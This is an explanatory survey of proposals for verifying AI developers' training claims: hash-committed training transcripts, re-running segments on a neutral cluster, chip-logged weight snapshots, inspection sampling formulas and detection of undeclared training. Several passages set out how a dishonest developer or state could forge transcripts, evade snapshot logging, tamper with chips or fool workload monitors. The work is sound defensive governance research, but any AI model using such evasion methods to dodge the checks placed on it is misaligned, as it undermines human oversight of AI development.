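# Verifying AI training records by re-running parts of the training on a neutral cluster

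## The problem and the basic ideas

Training-transcript verification is a proposed way to check a developer's account of how it made an AI model. The model is a very large file of numbers, and nobody can tell where the numbers came from just by looking at them. A developer may publish the file or only declare that it exists, and may claim to have trained the model on certain data, left out texts on writing software exploits, and stayed below an agreed limit on computing power. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) observes that outsiders mostly accept such claims because of the developer's reputation. Testing the finished model is not enough to check them, because it may have abilities that the tests do not bring out. The problem is how an outsider who distrusts the developer can check the account when the developer will show the outsider neither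 the data nor the model.

Under the proposed method, the developer records the training as it happens and hands over fingerprints of that record. Later, a computer cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust repeats parts of the training to check whether the results match the record. Researchers have tested parts of this method on small models, but nobody has built the full system. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents it as a high-level design with a list of unsolved problems.

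### What a training step does

A neural network computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights, but a model with one is enough to show how training works. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a weight *w*, which starts at 1. The training data are pairs of inputs and correct outputs, which the training program processes in small groups called batches. Batch A holds the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4). The model outputs 1 and 2, which are each too low by 2.

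The program combines the errors into one number, the loss, which here is the average of the squared errors. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. The gradient here is −6, so raising *w* lowers the loss. The program multiplies the gradient by a small factor, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a learning rate of 0.1, this one training step changes *w* from 1 to 1.6. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule as Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇L, where W is all the weights together, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the average loss over the batch.

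Now let batch B hold the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 6). Starting from 1.6, the gradient is −3 and *w* moves to 1.9. If the program takes the same two batches in the opposite order, it ends somewhere else:

| Order of batches | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| B, then A | 1 | 1.9 | 2.05 |

Anyone who wants to repeat a training run needs the starting weights and the data in their original order. Programs usually choose the starting weights and the order at random, but a computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a short number called the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence every time, so anyone who has it can repeat the random choices.

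Most real training runs use a more elaborate step. The popular optimizer Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, and uses them in each update. Restarting the run at 1.6 without these averages would lead to a different next step, which is why Shavit notes that a saved copy has to include them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights and the optimizer state at one moment of training. The stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment. If the developer of the toy model had saved *w* at 1, 1.6 and 1.9, an outsider could test the second step alone, starting from 1.6, without using batch A.

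The remaining tool is the hash function, which comes from cryptography and turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. If someone changes the 6 in batch B to a 7, the file gets a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Nor can anyone rebuild a large file from its hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash now and the file a year later, and the recipient will notice any change made in between. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Hashes show only whether two files are identical, which matters a good deal for training records. The weights 1.9 and 1.9000001 have unrelated hashes even though they are nearly the same number.

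### Prover and Verifier

Shavit calls the party that trained the model the Prover and the party that checks the Prover's account of the training the Verifier. He considers two settings. In the domestic setting, a government oversees companies on its own territory. It can impose civil and criminal penalties, and it already requires firms to keep financial and other records for inspection. In the international setting, the Verifier is another state or an international body. Shavit's precedent is the START arms treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random and in exchange could be certain that the United States kept to the same limits.

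The international setting is more demanding. A company can perhaps tamper with its records, but a state can also use government hackers, attack the hardware it holds and pressure the chip's manufacturer. The state must also agree to the checks and continue to allow them.

How much the Verifier must check depends on how the Prover is likely to behave. Shavit assumes the Prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain from breaking the rules and will do so, but only if it can still appear compliant. The Verifier therefore needs only a high enough chance of exposing false statements, so it can check a sample of a record that would be impractical to check in full. Shavit would treat open refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do when a firm withholds its books.

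The assumption that a high enough chance of detection deters cheating seems reasonable for a company facing fines, but it is shakier for states. In a June 2026 report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the AI company Anthropic argues that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on while the others pause could take the lead. Defecting quietly is consistent with the covert adversary model, but a government seeking that lead might accept a risk of exposure that would deter any firm. How much risk it would accept can't be determined from the properties of the checking method.

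### From ownership disputes to rules on training

The core technique is older than the wish to regulate training and was developed for other purposes. Jia and colleagues wanted a way to settle who owns a model. If a thief copies a model's weights and claims to have trained it, the true owner has little evidence to refute the claim. They also wanted an owner who distributes training across many machines, some of them faulty or hostile, to be able to check that the results come from honest computation.

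Their proposal, proof-of-learning, has the trainer log the batches used and the intermediate weights, so that a verifier can recompute any steps it likes. One inspiration was proof-of-work, the scheme by which Bitcoin miners show that they have spent computing power on a puzzle, though here the work is the training itself. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if applying the update rule to any entry gives a result within a tolerance ε of the next entry.

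Such a log is meant to serve as proof because a thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the training path that led to them. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards through the training steps takes at least as much computation as training forwards. They assume the thief has the full dataset and every optimizer setting, but not the randomness of the original run. However, they count a forgery as a successful attack only if it takes less computation than the training it supposedly documents. This criterion is sensible in an ownership dispute, since a thief who must do as much computation as a whole training run has little reason to steal.

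Shavit saw that a similar log could serve a regulator, but that the regulator would face a stronger opponent. This Prover did train the model, so it holds the true record and can use it to construct a false one. It may also be willing to spend twice what the original run cost if that gets it a forbidden model that nobody discovers. The Verifier also needs the log to describe the computing that produced these particular weights, rather than just show that the developer did a large amount of honest computing. Shavit calls this problem proof-of-training-transcript, where the transcript is the full record of the run, and thinks it strictly harder than proof-of-learning. That judgment is hard to dispute, especially since other researchers had by then found forgeries that passed the original proof-of-learning checks.

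His framework combines measures in three places. On the chip, built-in software copies the part of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and logs a hash of the copy. At the data center, the Prover keeps a transcript of every run and gives the Verifier hashes of it. The two sides then use a neutral cluster, a set of chips they both trust, to test whether the transcript would have led to the logged weights. Along the supply chain, governments keep a directory of who owns which chips, so that inspectors can pick some at random and look for logs that the Prover failed to report. These measures depend on one another, because a truthful transcript of one run does not rule out a second run on hidden chips, and the Verifier cannot use a logged hash without a transcript to check it against. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates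 checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones.

If all this worked, the Verifier could enforce rules on a run's total computing power, the presence of certain texts in its data, the share of training done by reinforcement learning (training by reward), or the model's score on an agreed test. Shavit compares the task to nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, just as the same chips can train harmless or harmful models, so an inspector can't learn what the owner is doing with the equipment just by counting it.

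The experiments cover much less than the framework does. Choi and colleagues tested ways of spotting false transcripts on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to about a billion weights. They also assumed that the Verifier is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them safe. Their results bear on whether a Verifier can tell a true record from a false one, but leave open whether it can do so without seeing the data and weights.

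### Why the Verifier cannot repeat the whole run

Re-running a stretch of training tests part of the record, but Shavit gives four reasons why re-running all of the training will not work.

The Prover would probably refuse to let the Verifier repeat the full training run, because this would expose the training data, the weights and the settings. These are the developer's most valuable secrets and, between states, possibly military ones. The files therefore go to a neutral cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes and reports only whether the record passed. A zero-knowledge proof would be a more elegant solution, since it shows cryptographically that a computation produced the claimed result without revealing its inputs, but Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs could not handle long sequences of updates on models with billions of weights.

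The second obstacle is that repeating the full training run takes as much computing as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditing every AI developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one, and he notes that in the history of arms control, the most stringent checks may have made states less willing to comply. A practical method therefore has to re-run only a small share of the segments.

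Even a Verifier with the money and files to repeat the training would not get exactly the same weights, because small hardware irregularities make two runs of the same updates diverge. The Verifier cannot check the repeated weights against the hash on record, since any difference in the weights changes the hash and an honest record would fail. Instead, it has to measure the distance between the two sets of weights and decide how much to tolerate, and a dishonest Prover can exploit that tolerance.

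The last reason is that a false record may fit the same weights. In the toy example, batch A followed by batch B takes *w* from 1 to 1.9, but so does batch B alone. A developer who had used both could report only B, and a complete repeat would give the same result. In a real model this will not happen by chance, because even the share of the weights held on one chip has far more than 2 to the power of a million possible values. But a Prover could deliberately search for a second history, or simply claim that the final weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. More computing does not help the Verifier here, because repeating the false record would produce the same weights. The Verifier needs rules that limit which records are acceptable, such as requiring the starting point to be generated from a short seed by a known formula. It also needs the Prover to commit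 to parts of the record before either side knows what the final weights will be.

### The demand for verification in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Its 1,224 signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It describes companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but it prescribes no method and does not mention training records. A year earlier, Baker and colleagues had connected this problem to verification, writing that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development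 if they cannot trust that others will do the same.

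## What the developer records and commits to

The developer records a training transcript, which the Verifier later checks. Shavit writes it as T = {M, D, W}, where M is the code and settings, D is the training data in the order the program used it, and W is the checkpoints. The transcript must contain everything an outsider needs to repeat any segment of the training. If something is missing, the re-run ends at different weights, and an honest developer appears to have falsified the transcript.

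### The contents of the transcript

M covers everything that determines how training proceeds, apart from the data and the weights. Shavit lists the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the random seed and the loss function. Choi and colleagues add the choice of model, the optimizer and possibly details of the software and hardware. If even one setting is wrong, the re-run produces different weights. In the toy model with one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 moves *w* from 1 to 1.6 in the first step, while 0.05 would move it only to 1.3.

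Code can also behave in ways that its settings don't specify. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid this problem by saving the program itself. The software libraries JAX and PyTorch can compile a training step into a closed program, whose output depends only on its inputs, and a later replay runs that same program.

The random seed can affect the training data as well as the starting weights. Programs that train on images often crop or mirror each picture at random, so a re-run with different random numbers trains on different pictures. For a segment that starts partway through the run, the original seed may not be enough, because the random number generator's state has changed by then. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) therefore save the state of these random alterations with every checkpoint. Shavit warns that without the seed for the starting weights,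 a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights.

D has to preserve the order of the batches, since the toy model ends at 1.9 or 2.05 depending on which batch comes first. The transcript does not need to include another copy of an item each time the program uses it. The developer can number the training items, store one hash for each, and list the numbers in the order the program used them. The developer must still keep the items themselves, because the training can't be re-run from hashes alone.

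The intermediate checkpoints in W let the Verifier re-run part of the training without starting from the beginning. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which gave them 18 segments of about 490 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Closer checkpoints reduce the computation needed to repeat each segment but take more storage. *Verde* (2025), a scheme for settling disputes between trainers who report different results, avoids some of this storage. The trainers save a few checkpoints, find the first one on which they disagree, and re-run only the segment before it with more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until a single step remains. With ten checkpoints at each level, the re-runs add up to about 11% of the original training.

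Leaving the optimizer state out of a checkpoint can change a re-run considerably. Suppose the toy model uses momentum, a simple optimizer that adds 0.9 times its previous running total to each new gradient. The first step is the same as before, and *w* reaches 1.6 with a running total of −6. At the second step the gradient is −3, so the new total is −3 + 0.9 × (−6) = −8.4 and *w* moves to 2.44. A re-run from a checkpoint that contains *w* but not the running total would use only the gradient of −3 and move *w* to 1.9.

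### Committing to the record without showing it

The Prover at first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. A single hash of the whole transcript would fix its contents, but the Prover would then have to produce the whole transcript whenever the Verifier wanted to check one file. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the Verifier check one file without receiving the others.

Take eight checkpoints, C1 to C8. The Prover hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78. Two more rounds of pairing give h1234 and h5678, and finally a single hash, the root, which the Prover hands over. If the Verifier later picks C3, the Prover gives the neutral cluster that file and three further hashes:

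| The Prover supplies | The cluster computes |
|---|---|
| C3 | h3, from C3 |
| h4 | h34, from h3 and h4 |
| h12 | h1234, from h12 and h34 |
| h5678 | the root, from h1234 and h5678 |

If the result equals the recorded root, C3 is the checkpoint the Prover committed to. To substitute a different file, the Prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is impractical. The three extra hashes take 96 bytes with the common SHA-256 function, whereas Shavit expects a checkpoint of a large model to take terabytes. Doubling the number of checkpoints adds one hash to each opening, so each opening in a tree over 1,024 checkpoints needs ten.

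Hashes of training data still leak some information, because anyone who already has a text can hash it and look for a match. In Shavit's procedure, the Prover reports hashes of the individual data points, so a Verifier could find out whether a particular book was among them. Liu and Sharma deliberately offer this kind of lookup so that outsiders can check whether a model was trained on a given sample. A developer who wants to prevent such lookups can mix a secret random number into each hash.

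### What a hash can prove

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) applied hash trees to training three years before Shavit's proposal. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, was concerned with poisoning, in which an attacker adds crafted examples to the training data to manipulate the model. The developer signs the root of a tree that holds a description of the network, the training rule with its seeds, and a hash of every training item. For each checkpoint, the tree also holds the number of steps so far, the weights, any optimizer state, and the numbers identifying the items used before the next checkpoint.

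A verifier can then repeat the whole training or only selected stretches. For a stretch, it confirms that the two checkpoints belong to the tree and that the data match their hashes, then trains from the first checkpoint and checks that the result is identical to the second. Berghoff assumes that training is deterministic, meaning that the information in the tree fully determines the result. Under that assumption, repeating the whole training would expose any false entry that affects the result. But large runs rarely repeat bit for bit, so an honest developer could fail this exact comparison. The tree still works without the assumption. Nguyen and colleagues also use one, but accept a re-run that ends close enough to the committed weights. They tested the re-runs on models with up to about 500,000 weights and left for later work the public ledger that would store the commitments.

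Berghoff also describes a lie that hashing cannot expose. A developer can run many extra steps on a large amount of poisoned data between two checkpoints, but record only an ordinary number of steps. The hashes are all correct because the developer computed them from the false record. More generally, a Prover could invent eight checkpoints and build a valid tree over them. A hash proves only that a record has not changed since the commitment, so the Verifier needs other evidence, such as a re-run, to determine whether the record was true to begin with.

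Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a developer can publish code, data and weights that do not belong together, and that outsiders could not detect this by retraining, since training twice can give different weights. They propose using a security chip, found in most servers, to measure the software on the machine and bind the training inputs to the resulting weights. This provides evidence about the training itself, as long as the chip and the measured software are sound. Their demonstration covers only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it when they published.

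### Committing before training

A commitment made after training still has some value, because the Prover has to settle on one account before it knows how the Verifier will test it. Shavit suggests that Verifiers keep a secret collection of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. But a Prover that commits after training already knows the final weights and can search for a false history that leads to them.

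Shavit therefore proposes that the Prover commit to the settings and the data batches at the start. The chip's built-in software would log the hash of this plan, which would prove that the plan is older than any copy of the weights the chip logs later. When the Prover commits, it doesn't know which weights the training will produce or when the chip will copy them, so it cannot tailor a false plan to fit them. It could try to do the real training first and then commit to a false plan, but properly monitored chips would have logged weights from that earlier training too. Choi and colleagues constrain the plan further by deriving the random seed from the data.

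*OVIG* (2026) has the trainer publish root hashes of the initial model and the dataset in advance, along with the optimizer, batch size and stopping rule. The checkers can then work out the order of the batches before training begins. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have the scientist post a "blueprint", a full specification of a single training attempt. They do not ask for it at the outset, so the scientist may experiment freely, and only the attempts submitted for verification go on record. Researchers rarely know the final design until they have tried several, so an early commitment would force a premature choice or be too vague to guarantee anything.

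That freedom suits science better than regulation, because the unrecorded experiments are also training runs and may break the rules. But a developer of a large model can hardly foresee everything either. Aguirre and Millet expect many developers to make unplanned changes to get a working product, and to have reasons not to report them. A rule could allow such changes but require the developer to commit to each new setting or dataset before using it, with each new hash covering the previous one. This would not help much with reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance.

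Liu and Sharma have built a chain like this, except that it records each update as it happens instead of announcing it beforehand. Each entry holds fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and the system replays a random sample of updates during training. When it replayed 1% of the updates for a model with 2.02 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The slowdown is close to the 20% overhead that Shavit thought developers would resist. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot alter or imitate. A company might find that difficult, but it is risky to assume that a state could not do it.

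### From the last checkpoint to the published weights

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, as described, would let a scientist commit to segments from one training run and submit the weights from a different one. To prevent this, the Verifier has to check that the hash of each segment's final weights equals the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and that the last hash equals that of the submitted model. These comparisons can be exact even though re-runs are not, because the Verifier is comparing copies of the same saved file.

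The match lasts only as long as the file stays the same. Developers often fine-tune a model before release, merge it with others by averaging their weights, or compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, and each of these changes the hash. Saving the same values in another number format can also change it. For example, in *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural network computations, the hash covers the raw bytes, the number type and the shape of each block of weights.

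The developer could extend the transcript to cover fine-tuning, merging and compression. Fine-tuning is more training, so the developer can record its settings, data and checkpoints in the same way, starting from the last checkpoint of the main run. Neither Shavit nor Nguyen and colleagues discuss merging or compression, but the same approach should work if the developer records the formula used. The neutral cluster could then average or round the recorded weights and check that the result has the same hash as the published file. Every model that went into a merge would need a verified transcript, because one undocumented model could bring in the effects of forbidden data.

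Another option is a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. Liu and Sharma project each block of weights onto a smaller set of numbers and use these to test whether a released model belongs to the recorded run. In their attack experiments, they allowed a relative difference of about one part in 100,000, which suits weights stored with 32 bits. Rounding to 16 bits causes larger errors, so a 16-bit copy would presumably fail the test. A looser limit would let it pass but also give a dishonest developer more room to alter the weights.

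### The definition of a Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Shavit defines what a complete solution would have to achieve. A Proof-of-Training-Transcript protocol is a pair (R, V), where R is the procedure the Prover follows when training and reporting, and V is the Verifier's check. Wₜ stands for the weights that the training really produced. The definition sets these conditions:

- The Verifier accepts an honest transcript with high probability: Pr[V(T, Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁.
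- The check is cheap. The protocol is "J-efficient" if V takes at most time J.
- Forgery is expensive. The protocol is "F-hard" if no algorithm A that runs in less than time F can turn the true transcript T into a false one, A(T), such that Pr[V(A(T), Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₂.

A transcript counts as false only if the number of data points inserted or deleted reaches a threshold δ₃, or the settings differ from the true ones by at least δ₄ on some agreed measure. A transcript that hides a handful of texts may therefore not count as false, which matters if the rule forbids those texts. A good protocol makes checking take little compute (a small J) and forging take a lot (a large F). If a run took a million chip-hours, the Verifier might want to check it in ten thousand, while a forger would need many millions.

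If δ₂ is small, the last condition rules out only forgeries that pass almost every time, so it would allow one that passed half the time. For their related problem, Choi and colleagues set the stricter condition that the Verifier must reject any feasible forgery with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Shavit probably meant something similar, since a Verifier that missed half of all forgeries would not deter many people.

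Shavit left the problem unsolved. It is harder than proof-of-learning because, under the definition, A starts from the true transcript and F may have to be far larger than the compute used in the original run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as proving that a transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the observed weights. A second genuine transcript leading to the same weights would do little harm in an ownership dispute, but it would let a Prover facing a regulator report whichever transcript used the permitted data.

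### How close open releases come

Most of a transcript can be public if the developer has no secrets to protect. Liu and Sharma distinguish "open-weight" releases, which include the weights and the model's design but not the training data or procedure, from "open training", which includes all four. An open-weight release contains little more than the last entry of W.

The research group EleutherAI published something much closer to a full transcript for Pythia, a family of language models it released in 2023: the training data, checkpoints from throughout the training and the exact order of the data in training. Choi and colleagues could therefore test whether Pythia's checkpoints fitted the data reported just before them, using only the weights and the data. To re-run a segment, a Verifier would also need the optimizer state at the segment's start, the full settings and suitable hardware.

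Pythia was released for research, and no chips logged its weights for a Verifier during training. An outsider can therefore test whether the published data and checkpoints are consistent with each other, but has no independent record of the original run to compare them with.

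## Weight snapshots logged by the chips

An accurate transcript can still leave out most of what a developer did. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and trains a permitted model on 60,000 of them. It hands over a truthful transcript, and every segment that the neutral cluster re-runs matches. The transcript does not show what the other 40,000 chips were doing, or what all 100,000 did the month after. Shavit concedes that publishing hashed transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models.

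One way to close this gap is to account for all the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the Verifier check the entries, and then argues that too little unaccounted chip time remains for a forbidden run. In 30 days, 100,000 chips supply three million chip-days. If the chips are Nvidia H100s working at full speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training) needs only about 116,000 chip-days. To rule out such a run, the register would have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time.

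Shavit's solution is to have the chips log snapshots of the weights. The developer needs a transcript for every model it trains, because any model's weights may appear in the log. Logged weights that no transcript can explain would suggest an undeclared training run.

### How a chip records its weights

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so the training program splits the weights into shards and gives each chip one. A shard holds millions or billions of numbers, and the chip updates them after every training step. A copy of the shard at any moment is therefore a trace of the run up to that point. Shavit's logging works as follows:

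1. At every clock cycle, with a very small probability, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. The firmware sends a copy of the shard to the host computer, which saves it in the Prover's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard, using the chip's processing power to do this cheaply.
4. The firmware saves the hash in permanent memory on the chip that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with a private key and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. It resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.

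The chips have to take snapshots at random times because a Prover who knew the timing could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot and put the real ones back afterwards.

From time to time, the Prover reports the logged hashes to the Verifier, together with hashes of the transcripts that explain them. The Verifier then picks some chips at random for physical inspection. The inspector can go to the data center, or the Prover can remove the storage from the servers and send the servers to a neutral site. The inspector checks that each chip's serial number matches the one requested. A match shows that the Prover has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector also reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

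The Prover must then supply the shard behind each hash to the neutral cluster, which checks whether re-running part of the transcript approximately reproduces that shard. The Prover must also keep transcripts of its small experiments, because the Verifier cannot tell from a shard alone whether it came from a large or small run.

Each snapshot covers only part of a model, so a Prover might try to invent a different model that contains the same shard. Shavit's intuition, which he does not prove, is that this would be about as hard as forging a transcript for the whole model. The invented weights would need a believable training history, and at each step they would have to supply the inputs and gradients that produce the recorded shard.

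### How many chips the Verifier must inspect

A large run occupies many chips, and the Verifier needs to find only one that logged it. Shavit gives the number of inspections as

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ / T

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips the Verifier inspects in each monitoring period |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| H | Computing power the run uses, in FLOP |
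| a | FLOP that one chip can perform per day |
| T | Length of the run in days |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period in days |
| C | Chips the Prover owns |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day |

Shavit projects that training a version of the language model Chinchilla with 280 billion weights would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In this example, the Prover does a run of that size and owns 100,000 H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and each chip logs an average of 0.1 snapshots a day.

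The run needs H/a ≈ 114,600 chip-days, so it occupies about 3,819 chips for the month, or 3.8% of the stock. A chip logs three snapshots a month on average and has an e⁻³ ≈ 5% chance of logging none. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8% × 95% ≈ 3.6% chance of both belonging to the run and holding a snapshot of it. The Verifier misses the run only if it picks no such chip. For a 90% chance of detecting the run, the formula gives a sample of 62.3 chips a month, or about 760 a year. Shavit's table has 771, which is the result of using the approximation log(1 − x) ≈ −x.

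Larger runs are easier to catch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk. A run fifty times that size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would occupy about 193,000 H100s for 30 days. If the Prover owned a million H100s, the Verifier would need only 12 inspections a month. The table compares this with a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the other assumptions unchanged.

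| Run | FLOP | Chips in use | Chips owned | Inspections a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 121 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,819 | 100,000 | 63 |
| Hypothetical large run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 192,901 | 1,000,000 | 12 |

If H is a legal limit, the formula applies to runs of at least twice that size. Only snapshots taken after the first H FLOP show a violation, because the Prover could have stopped before reaching the limit. To have a 90% chance of catching runs that total 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a Verifier has to set H at half that figure, which raises the number of inspections to about 126 a month.

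A Prover might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. If it stretches the 30-day run to 90 days, it needs only 1,273 chips, so each inspected chip is a third as likely to be one of them. But the Verifier now has three rounds of inspections. If it inspects 63 chips a month, the probability of detection falls only from 90.3% to 90.0%. Shavit calculated the effect for runs stretched up to a hundredfold and found that the probability always fell by less than 5%. He assumed that every inspected chip holds a snapshot, and considered runs that would originally have used up to 20% of the Prover's chips. The Prover would also have to wait much longer for its model.

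Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. If the Prover spread the same run over all 100,000 chips, it would finish in just over a day, and only about 11% of the chips would log a snapshot. But every chip would have taken part, so each inspection would have about an 11% chance of finding a snapshot from the run, instead of 3.6%.

Several companies or states could also pool their chips, each contributing so few that inspecting its stock alone would not reveal the run. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one stock. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

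More frequent snapshots would make each inspection more informative, but they slow down training. The chips in a run work in step, so the others may have to wait while one is frozen for a snapshot. With 3,819 chips and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a freeze would occur about every four minutes. If each freeze stopped the whole run for one second, the run would lose about 0.4% of its time. The run on 193,000 chips would lose about 22%. Logging a tenth as often would reduce the larger run's loss to about 2%, but the Verifier would have to inspect 45 chips a month instead of 12.

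### Weak points of the logging

The formula assumes that the chip copies the right part of its memory. Training programs store weights in different places, so the firmware has to find them. Shavit suggests that the chip log the regions where the Prover claims the weights are, along with the compiled program, so that the Verifier can later check this claim against the source code. A stricter option is to let chips run only programs that a trusted server has examined and signed. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover may disguise its weights and data, which would make either check harder.

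The firmware must also detect when a chip is training a model. Scientists use the same chips for climate simulations, which have no weights to log. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell training from such other work and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor, which is a serious limitation because the exempt chips could run the forbidden training.

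Researchers have since looked for outward signs of training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests the number of chips in use, steady work near peak speed, and communication patterns between chips that are typical of training. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats detection in this case as a statistical test on a facility's power draw, part of which the operator controls.

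*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead tests a monitor that compares a chip's electric current with reference recordings of declared work. The monitor flagged every kind of evasion in the experiment as long as the reference included all the declared workloads. When a declared workload was missing from both the reference and the data used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor gave an almost continuous alarm while that workload ran. When the workload was missing only from the reference, the threshold rose so far that the monitor no longer detected anything. Hidden training and ordinary non-AI computing received similar scores, so even a correct alarm shows only that the work is undeclared. An inspector could use such a monitor to choose which exempt chips to examine, but not to prove that they had trained a model.

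Shavit's logging also needs security hardware that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lack. He suggests permanently attaching each of these chips to a host processor that has the hardware and can manage the logging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists related research still to be done, such as making existing chips show signs of tampering and finding out whether a firmware update could turn their built-in processors into monitors. Replacing existing chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s, roughly the number of data-center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

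The Verifier can't sample chips it doesn't know about. At full speed, 314 hidden H100s could complete the run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. To keep the directory of chip owners complete, Shavit wants governments to count advanced chips as they leave the factory and record every transfer. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any that go missing. Fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023, so counting new ones is feasible, but finding those sold before the counting began is much harder.

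The Verifier must also be able to trust the firmware. Shavit proposes that chips load only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and that chipmakers sign only versions that log weights. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The chip must also block a return to older versions that don't log weights. A Prover could otherwise install the right version just before an inspection, so the chip must confirm remotely at an earlier date that it has the update.

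A Prover with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia does not claim that its Confidential Computing, a feature for protecting data during processing, is secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Shavit relies on inspectors to find the damage that most physical attacks leave behind. In the example above, a Prover would have to tamper with all 3,819 chips, and an inspector would need to notice the damage on only one. But inspections do not help against a theft of the chip's signing key that leaves no trace, or a back door that the chipmaker built in at a government's request. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust enough.

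*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as "Medium" and estimates that it needs one to five years of development. It rates a register of training transcripts as "High" and estimates less than a year. The paper describes logging as worth trying even on existing chips, though better security would make the logs more valuable. Ansari's April 2026 assessment places proof-of-training, including Shavit's snapshots, in the category "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

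### Recording traffic at the data center's edge

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect evidence without changing the AI chips. Network taps, which copy the data on a cable, would sit on every connection between the data center and the outside world. The taps would be part of a gateway that hashes the contents of all incoming and outgoing traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. An optical splitter would give the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, so the Prover can check that no other information leaks out.

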